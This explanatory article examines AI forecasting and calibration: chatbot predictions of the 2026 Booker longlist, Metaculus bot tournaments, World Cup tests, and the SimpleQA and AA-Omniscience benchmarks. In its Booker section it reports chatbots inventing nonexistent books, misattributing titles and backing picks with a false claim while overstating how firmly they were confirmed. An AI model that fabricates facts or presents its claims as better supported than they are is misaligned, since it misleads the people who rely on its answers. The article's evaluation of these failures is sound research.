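ChatGPT rated each book separately, which is the more useful format, but its star ratings weren't useful because they don't correspond to defined probabilities. If each star is worth 20 percentage points, the 13 ratings add up to 9.4 expected correct picks. The blog's human panel rarely gets more than three right, so probabilities for a list of 13 should probably average below 25%.

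The star ratings also seem to mix up several questions. To reach the longlist, a book has to come out in time, its publisher has to submit it (or the judges have to ask for it), and the judges have to choose it. Its chance of being longlisted is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. For example, if an untitled novel has a 50% chance of coming out in time, a 60% chance of then reaching the judges and a 30% chance of then being chosen, its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%. Even if the judges were certain to choose it once it reached them, its chance would be only 30%. ChatGPT gave its lowest rating, two stars, to a new novel by Maggie O'Farrell "if it lands before deadline". That novel, *Land*, existed, and Perplexity and Claude both listed it by name.

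Claude's warnings also had gaps. Its answer described the top nine as having solid, dated confirmation, but gave dates for only three. It also supported the choice of Rabih Alameddine's new novel with the false claim that his earlier book *The Angel of History* had made a Booker longlist. Calling a list speculative warns readers about the predictions, but they could easily still trust the supporting claims.

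### The results

The judges announced their longlist on 28 July. The Readers Room's *2026 Booker Prize Longlist* (2026) gives the scores for the chatbots and for the blog's five human panellists, who had each picked 13 books.

| | Titles named | Correct | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 13 | 3 | *John of John*, *The Palm House*, *The Things We Never Say* |
| Perplexity | 13 | 2 | *John of John*, *The End of Everything* |
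| Claude | 9 | 2 | *John of John*, *The Palm House* |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 0 | |
| Tracy, the best panellist | 13 | 4 | *John of John*, *The Disappearers*, *May We Feed the King*, *The Vivisectors* |

Two of the other four panellists got one each, and two got none. The chatbots averaged 1.75 and the people 1.2, although a person had the best list.

The blog counted correct titles out of 13 places, which penalized Claude for leaving four places without a firm title. Of the titles each chatbot named, Claude got 22% right, Gemini 23% and Perplexity 15%. Claude's vaguer predictions also did fairly well, as the longlist had three debuts and included Marlon James, who is from Jamaica. But these categories are so broad that most Booker longlists would probably include them, and they don't identify particular books.

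### Would random picks have done as well?

The judges chose the 13 longlisted books from 163, according to the Booker Prize Foundation's *Longlist for Booker Prize 2026 ‘rewards risk’* (2026). A book picked at random from the 163 therefore had about an 8% chance (13/163) of being on the longlist, and 13 random picks would include an average of 13 × 13/163 ≈ 1.04 longlisted books.

The chance of getting none right comes from multiplying the chances that each pick misses. The first misses with probability 150/163, the second with probability 149/162, and so on down to 138/151 for the thirteenth. The product is 32%. The same method gives the other scores:

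| Correct out of 13 random picks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One | 40% |
| Two | 21% |
| Three or more | 7% |
| Four or more | 1% |

Perplexity's two is unremarkable by this standard. Gemini's three is higher, but it was the best of four attempts, and if four people each picked 13 books at random, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one got three or more. ChatGPT's zero is also an ordinary score for a random picker. The stronger evidence against ChatGPT is that it listed books that don't exist, which a random picker would not have done.

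This comparison overstates how well random guessing would do, though, because the Foundation doesn't publish the list of 163 books and nobody outside the prize could have picked from it. The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Booker Prize 2023 Rules & Submissions* (2022) makes all submissions confidential between the publisher and the prize, and the Foundation's *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026), for the sister prize for translated fiction, has almost the same wording. According to Archives Hub's *Papers of the Booker Literary Prizes*, information about submissions in the archive stays closed for 20 years and material about the judging for 10.

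If 500 novels might qualify, a chatbot picking 13 of them at random would get only 0.34 right on average. Gemini, Perplexity and Claude did better, so they probably had some useful information, though perhaps not much. All three named *John of John*, which Jen called the most obvious pick and three of the five panellists also chose. Without it, their scores drop to two, one and one.

The secrecy also makes the misses hard to interpret. The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Booker Prize 2026 call-in nomination form* limits each imprint to three submissions and lets it suggest up to five more books to the judges. Ben Lerner's *Transcription* was on Perplexity's list and the lists of four panellists, and its absence from the longlist surprised several readers of the blog. The judges may have read it and preferred other books, or they may never have received it.

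### The same chatbot on another day

The blog ran its prompt once per chatbot and did not record which model versions it used or whether web search was on. Claude mentioned searching, but it is unclear from the other replies whether those chatbots did. ChatGPT gave the announcement date, which it could have looked up, yet it wrote that publishers had not announced many of the autumn's big novels. By mid-July they had announced many, and the other chatbots named several.

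A few days earlier, ChatGPT had given a completely different list for the panel's own predictions post, *2026 Booker Longlist Predictions*, where Jen (2026) printed it "with errors and all". The list correctly included *John of John* and a "new novel" by Marlon James, though Jen took off a point because ChatGPT had not given the title of James's book. It credited Lerner's *Transcription* to Deborah Levy and Emily St. John Mandel's *Exit Party* to Lerner. It also credited Sebastian Barry with a novel called *John Saturnall*, apparently a fragment of the title *John Saturnall's Feast*, a 2012 book by Lawrence Norfolk.

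The two lists have no book in common, and Levy is the only author on both. Jen had tightened the prompt in between, because the first list included a novel with no UK publisher, so the difference may not be due only to ChatGPT varying from one run to the next. But its score fell from one or two to none within a few days, a change as large as most of the gaps between the four chatbots, so ranking them on one reply each makes little sense.

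The human scores are just as unstable. In 2025, when ChatGPT first took part, Jen was the best panellist with four correct and Tracy had two (Jen, 2025, *2025 Booker Longlist*). A year later Tracy had four and Jen one. ChatGPT got two right in 2025, Katie Kitamura's *Audition* and David Szalay's *Flesh*, while the five panellists averaged 2.2. *Flesh* went on to win, but ChatGPT had predicted only that it would be longlisted, and Jen had picked it too. A test with thousands of questions, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, gives much steadier scores.

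Some of the chatbots' picks may have come from readers like these. One commenter on the 2026 predictions had recommended Avni Doshi's *The First House* and Megha Majumdar's *A Guardian and a Thief* on Reddit, and believed nobody else was discussing them. Gemini then began suggesting both books in Google searches and citing that recommendation as its source. Both were also on ChatGPT's first list. Majumdar's novel is a weak example because it had been a finalist for the US National Book Award and had plenty of other coverage. The explanation is more plausible for Doshi's novel, but it rests on one person's account.

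On 9 November the judges gave the prize to M. John Harrison's *The End of Everything*. The bookmakers had favoured Stuart and James, according to *'The End of Everything' by M. John Harrison wins the 2026 Booker* (Lawless, 2026). ChatGPT was the only one of the four chatbots to predict a winner in July, and it named Rachel Cusk, who was not on the longlist. Perplexity's list included Harrison's novel, but none of the panellists' lists did. Perplexity had put it last of 13, with no reason or rating, so readers could not tell whether it was there as a strong candidate or to fill the final place.

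## Forecasting tournaments: scoring probabilities for events not yet decided

One prize list a year provides too little data to show whether a chatbot's probabilities are any good. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking hundreds of questions in a few months. A typical one from early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The answer is undecided when a question opens, so no model can have memorised it. Entrants submit probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known.

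Numerical probabilities make calibration measurable. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 100 unrelated events, there is about a 95% chance that between 61 and 79 of them will happen. A forecaster who gives the same probabilities and sees only 50 of the events happen has almost certainly been overconfident.

### The logarithmic score

The Brier score is one way to mark such forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs many of the tournaments, instead bases its scores on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% on the right outcome scores 0, 50% scores −0.69 and 1% scores −4.6. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that 0% scores minus infinity.

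Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the score is highest. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, also lists the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a proper rule. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, a straight line in p, so someone who believes an event is 60% likely minimises the expected penalty by claiming 100%.

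A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus corrects for this with the *peer score*, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question. A peer score of zero is average, and the peer scores on a question add up to zero. With two forecasters, A and B, A's peer score is 100 × ln(p_A/p_B), which Metaculus calls the head-to-head score.

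Suppose two forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions and pick the same side each time, one with 99% confidence and the other with 70%. They are right eight times.

| | Overconfident (99%) | Cautious (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head score on each of the 8 hits | +34.7 | −34.7 |
| Head-to-head score on each of the 2 misses | −340.1 | +340.1 |
| Average over ten questions | −40.3 | +40.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.170 |

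The overconfident forecaster wins eight questions out of ten and still loses heavily overall. The cautious forecaster should have said 80%, but that would have gained only 2.6 points per question. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty that turns out wrong much more harshly than the Brier score does.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has used head-to-head scores to compare AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters chosen for their track records. Its report on the spring 2026 tournament describes a field of 173 bots and a set of 297 scored questions, 99 of which ten professionals also answered. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the 99 used for the comparison. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it among themselves,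 while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the next round by 0.26 points per question. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The last column below converts each score into a probability, for a case where the professionals had given the actual outcome a 70% chance.

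| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37, so a real human lead of almost five points was still plausible. The improvement over 2025 is far too large to dismiss as luck.

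The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer 2026, professionals took six of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard, including the first four. That was down from nine of the top ten in spring and all ten in the second quarter of 2025. AI may have contributed to the human results, though. Metaculus reported that the professionals in the 2025 round had AI tools to speed up their research, although those it asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more.

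### What a bot does that a single chatbot reply does not

The simplest bots in the tournament are Metaculus's own. Each one searches for news, puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, gets five forecasts from a model and submits an aggregate of them. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes before it gives a probability.

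Asking five times helps because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the variation is random, averaging five answers cuts its variance to a fifth, and taking the median keeps a single stray 99% from badly hurting the score. In a 2025 survey of 19 prize-winning bot makers, those who aggregated several forecasts scored much higher than those who didn't, though they may have been better at other things too. One bot maker also kept its bot's probabilities away from 0% and 100% to avoid large losses from occasional overconfidence.

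Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that every run shares, such as a missed news story, and adding weak forecasters makes the combined forecast less accurate. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26.

More elaborate systems now beat the simple recipe. Metaculus's best in-house bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a bot from the company Preseen that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he also reports that bots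 can't open some web pages and are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

None of this happens when someone asks a chatbot a question once and gets back a name, as Deutsche Welle did with the Nobel Prizes. But the underlying models are catching up with the specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind.

### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

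People and bots also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and Preseen's bot came third. In the summer edition, which ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The Cup is a less careful comparison than the one between the two teams. It has about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that every forecasting competition involves a lot of luck. With many entrants and few questions, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky. On 20 August, a month before the final result was reported, a bot called laertes led with 661 points and a human was second with 621. Bots were also fourth and fifth, which is better evidence that the bots belong near the top than first place alone.

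ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best AI systems had probably reached parity, meaning their results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its complaint about ageing human benchmarks is reasonable, because forecasts people made some time ago, on other questions, are a poor comparison for a current model's. Its argument that Metaculus's professionals have won every round by a "large margin" is less convincing, because neither of the 2026 rounds had such a margin.

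ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. A system can score well on those questions by copying the market price, even if it has no forecasting ability of its own.

### Seven models at the World Cup

The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence football championship* announced a public test in which leading models would predict every match of the 2026 men's World Cup. The public ranking gives five points for the exact score, two for the right goal difference and one for the right outcome. These points reward a good single guess but ignore how sure the model was, so the researchers also scored the models' probabilities.

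*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) reports how well seven models forecast all 104 matches. Each model forecast every match with and without web search, at three times and with two versions of the prompt, for a total of 8,736 forecasts. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for home win, draw and away win, so it runs from 0 to 2, and giving each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. In the main comparison, a day before kickoff, the models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

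Web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512, a reliable but small gain. Some models often skipped the search when it was available, and one searched in fewer than half of its forecasts. Waiting until two hours before kickoff, when team news is usually out, barely improved the score further.

Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities, compared them with what happened, and found decent calibration. The curves broadly followed the line of perfect calibration, with deviations in several places but no consistent overconfidence. Averaging can hide opposite errors in individual models, so this result does not show that each model is calibrated.

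The researchers also asked the models for an overall confidence between 0 and 1, separate from the match probabilities. The outcome a model rated most likely was right in 49.8% of the forecasts in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1% of those in the highest. Confidence was therefore useful for distinguishing easier matches from harder ones, but the figure should not be read as the chance of being right.

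With search on, shortly before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497, almost the same as the 0.498 scored by the bookmakers' closing odds with the margin removed. Some of the skill probably came from the bookmakers, because the models mentioned odds or markets in their explanations 60 percentage points more often when search was available, though an explanation doesn't prove what caused a forecast. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with six models in *WorldCup Arena* and found that the models usually backed the bookmaker's favourite. The models picked the right outcome 63.9% of the time, the same rate as backing the favourite in every match.

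Both tests also support the suspicion that agreement among chatbots is weak evidence that they are right. In the Cologne test, the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and the combined forecast of all seven had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than the average model's. Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote gave no improvement.

Predicting the champion is closer to the Nobel question, since there are many candidates and only one result. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the whole tournament before it began, and only GPT-5.5 Thinking chose Spain, which won. As with Carson's Nobel, a single result is weak evidence of calibration.

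### From football to a secret jury

News and sport leave a lot of public evidence. Before a match, a bot can look up injuries, recent results and the odds. On news questions, it can often do well by predicting no change. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, and Metaculus instructs the model in its prompt to put extra weight on the status quo. A literature prize has no status quo, because somebody new has to win. The most relevant evidence is in the jury's private discussions, which a bot can't find by searching.

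Some of the skill should still carry over. A good forecasting bot would probably spread a total probability of 100% over many writers and correct the bookmakers' odds for their margin. That is better than naming Can Xue and giving reasons, but there is little reason to expect the bot to beat the odds by much, since it would have the same public information as everyone else.

It would also be very hard to find out. When Carson won, Betsson's odds scored 158 points more than Ladbrokes' on Metaculus's scale, far more than the differences between good forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives the favourite a 20% chance every year, another says 10%, and 10% is correct. The second outscores the first by an average of 3.7 points a year, but the yearly difference has a standard deviation of about 24. It would take roughly 175 annual prizes for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

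Pooling dozens of prizes would shorten the wait, provided that success in predicting one jury is evidence of success in predicting another. According to Alexander, researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions. Until somebody tests this on juries, a bot's record on elections and football is a reason to trust how it handles probabilities, but only a weak reason to trust its favourite for the Nobel.

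## SimpleQA: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, is a test of 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). It became the standard test of short factual answers, and OpenAI also used it to compare models' confidence with their accuracy.

### How OpenAI wrote and checked the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test. A human annotator, whom OpenAI calls an AI trainer, wrote each question along with an answer and a link to a supporting web page. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

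Each SimpleQA question needed a single answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this rule because "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are both right, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season, since a later season could change the answer. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models with later training cutoffs would have no advantage. These rules exclude undisclosed and undecided facts, so "I don't know" is never the best possible reply, though it is better than a wrong answer.

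The questions also had to be hard. Trainers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A score of 40% on SimpleQA therefore doesn't mean that a model is wrong 60% of the time in ordinary use. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, overlooked this selection at first and had to correct its article.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

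A ChatGPT model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does a reply that gives only part of the answer without contradicting it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

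| Model (2024) | F-score | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.8 | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o's accuracy among attempted questions, but its other figures imply 38.6%.)

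Per hundred questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 9 fewer right answers than GPT-4o and about 25 fewer wrong ones. Many users would prefer that, but GPT-4o has the higher F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy among attempted questions. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets c right, its F-score is 2c/(A + N). One more guess with probability p of being right adds 1 to A and, on average, p to c, which raises the F-score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. A guess with a 20% chance of being right would therefore have raised GPT-4o's F-score, on average. Wei and colleagues note a weaker version of this problem, that guessing always improves the F-score when the chance of being right is 50% or more. They suggest subtracting points for wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience later did.

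The grades also don't reflect how sure a reply sounds, so calibration has to be measured separately. "Michio Sugeno, but I'm not certain" gets the same grade as "Michio Sugeno", and a wrong name is graded incorrect even when hedged.

### Two ways to measure calibration

For the first measurement, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 bins of equal width and plotted the share of right answers in each bin against the stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the two would match. All four OpenAI models they tested were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was well below their stated confidence. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones.

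How the trainers chose the questions probably explains some of this. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the test then drops 50 questions because earlier versions of the model answered them correctly, and this model also got all 50 right, only 30 of its remaining 50 answers, or 60%, are right. The same model now looks 20 points overconfident.

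The second measurement infers a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer, rather than from the confidence it states. The researchers asked the model each question 100 times at temperature 1, a setting at which the software picks each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. If the most frequent answer was "Michio Sugeno" and it came up 60 times, the model's confidence in that answer would be 60%. The researchers then grouped the questions by how common the most frequent answer was and checked how often that answer was right in each group.

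Accuracy rose with answer frequency for all four models, and for o1-preview accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. Both measurements used the same questions, so difficulty can't be the only reason stated confidence did worse. The models' repeated answers apparently contained information about their uncertainty that their stated percentages did not.

A model can repeat a wrong answer every time, so a high answer frequency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get simple questions right consistently, across retries and slight changes to the question (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

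### Reading confidence from probabilities

Researchers can also read a model's confidence from its token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of doing this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

The simplest method uses multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The researchers measured the probability that the next token was A, B or C, and for the largest models these probabilities were well calibrated. Using single-token options helps because the probability of a freely written answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The models were biased against choosing it, which suggests they may also do poorly on questions that have no right answer.

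For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but was reasonably calibrated with 20. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them, perhaps because it could see the alternatives.

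They also trained an extra output, called P(IK) for "I know", to estimate whether the model knows the answer before it writes one. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions, and it rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. It did not carry over well to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it had a Brier score of 0.431 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

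### Agreement in meaning

Counting repeated answers has a practical problem, which is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like different answers to a computer. Wei and colleagues matched the text itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning instead. They sampled ten answers to a question and used a language model to check which ones imply each other. If A implies B and B implies A, the two go into the same group. They then computed the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

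H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. In the simplest version, pᵢ is just the share of the answers in that group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split seven, two and one, H is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is making the answer up.

Entropy can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but it can't be calibrated directly because it isn't a probability. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly picked wrong answer than for a randomly picked right one about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy computed from exact wordings and 70% for P(True). The models were small by current standards, and P(True) improved with size, so the three methods may rank differently now.

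The method can only detect errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers will agree and the entropy will be zero. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched, and so flagged a correct answer as a likely invention.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on SimpleQA and three other tests, base models were nearly always well calibrated if they answered without reasoning first. A base model has had the initial training on text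 but not the later training that makes it a chatbot. Even base models with under a billion parameters, which have little factual knowledge, were well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with the initial training, which in effect applies the logarithmic score from the forecasting tournaments to the model's predictions of the training text. If a model gave a 70% probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, it could improve its score by lowering that probability a little. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They assume, but have not proved, that training finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn.

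Chatbots were often overconfident on the same measure. Many companies train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and can remove the variation that the method depends on. Suppose a model gives two names probabilities of 60% and 40%, and these are also their true chances of being right. If it samples names in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first name, it is right 60% of the time and gets more reward, but the answer now appears in 100% of samples. On an undecided question, a chatbot might likewise name Can Xue in all 50 samples because she is the favourite, even if her chance of winning the Nobel is only 20%.

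This makes o1-preview's good result in 2024 a little surprising, since OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning. The result may look better than it should because answers were matched by exact text. Counting different wordings of the same answer separately lowers that answer's frequency, which hides some overconfidence. The harm such training does to calibration may also be reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on human feedback appeared badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. The higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so a split of 99% to 1% becomes about 86% to 14%.

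The methods differ in how much access to the model they need:

| Method | Access needed | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of the reply | 1 |
| Frequency of the same answer | Text of the replies | 100 in SimpleQA |
| Probabilities of lettered options | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1, or 5 with alternatives |
| P(IK) | The model's parameters, to train the extra output | None after training |
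| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities; text alone for the simplest version | 10 |
| Share of answers with the same meaning | Text of the replies | 50 |

A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is as a percentage, or ask it the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, that is a good reason to doubt them, though getting the same answer each time is only mildly reassuring.

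### SimpleQA Verified and the latest scores

SimpleQA is repetitive. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dropping questions whose sources disagreed. They also removed 809 questions because the websites with the answers had restricted AI companies' use of their pages.

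The new grader also treats numbers differently. The original grader marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new one accepts anything within about 5%, although the question asks for the exact number. Adding ranges like this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the first results, at 55.3%, while Claude Opus 4 had 19.2%. But Gemini attempted 99% of the questions and Claude 36%. On the questions they attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.9% and 54.1%. Claude might have answered many of the questions it declined correctly. With search tools, models answered nearly every question correctly.

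Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro that December. By December 2026, the best score listed on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page was 94%, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for an Anthropic model released in the same month. Most of SimpleQA is therefore no longer obscure to the best model, but the hardest questions in Li's test of 1,400 facts show that other facts are still obscure to it.

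These later scores don't measure abstention, which SimpleQA's third grade was meant to record. Since August 2026, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI has told models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for their single best guess. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so a low score could mean either ignorance or caution. The new instruction makes the scores a better measure of stored knowledge. Epoch AI also suspects that the test had leaked into Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data, which would make that model's score a poor guide to how well it answers questions about other obscure facts.

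Google has since built another short-answer test, FACTS Parametric. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), it requires stable answers, as SimpleQA does, but its questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia has to support every answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers as not matching the answer key. Wei and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that 15 mismatches were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's. The other 28 came from faulty questions, about 3% of the 1,000. Some were ambiguous, such as a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

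Haas and colleagues removed far more, dropping 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) at the stage where they compared sources. They may have been stricter, but they had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and such questions tend to have more wrong answer keys. For example, if 3% of all keys are wrong, and all three models are marked wrong on every one of those questions and on 40% of the others, then about 7% of the questions that all three miss have wrong keys.

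Even a careful check against sources can fail if the checker misreads the question. Mike Caulfield's *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* describes how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, checked an article in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. The article stated that "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony." PolitiFact wrote that this appeared to be wrong because the medicine prize had come first in recent years.

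Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for many years, wanted to use the sentence as an example of an AI error. He first ran it through Claude with a long fact-checking prompt he had written. The reply supported Grokipedia and linked to the programme of the 2024 ceremony. A second round of searching turned up a likely cause of the confusion. The medicine prize is announced first, in October, but the physics prize is presented first, at the ceremony in December. Caulfield confirmed the order on a video of the ceremony. PolitiFact then checked with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

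If this had been a SimpleQA question with "medicine" as the reference answer, the grader would have marked a model wrong for saying "physics". A second trainer might not have caught the mistake, because someone who reads "presented" as "announced" will find the announcement schedule on a reliable website and agree with the first trainer. Caulfield found that the free version of Google's AI Mode also confused the two orders, so the grader could have marked a model correct for making the same error.

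Wrong answer keys also distort calibration. If 3% of the keys are wrong and the model's answers never match them, a perfectly calibrated model that states 95% confidence will appear to be right only about 92% of the time. This three-point gap is too small to explain the overconfidence measured in 2024, but key errors matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 94% on SimpleQA Verified has missed 60 of the 1,000 questions. If 1% of the keys are still wrong, up to 10 of those 60 answers could be correct.

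## AA-Omniscience: a test that penalises wrong answers

A model can raise its F-score on SimpleQA by guessing, even when the guess is more likely wrong than right. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025. Like SimpleQA, it consists of hard factual questions with short answers, but its questions come from professional fields and its prompt includes permission to decline.

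### Questions written by an automated agent

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Unlike SimpleQA, whose questions were written by people, it used an automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write, filter and revise the questions, and people only reviewed the results.

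The agent takes facts from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation, and turns each into a question with a short, exact answer. It then revises ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also removes questions about the source document itself, such as when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

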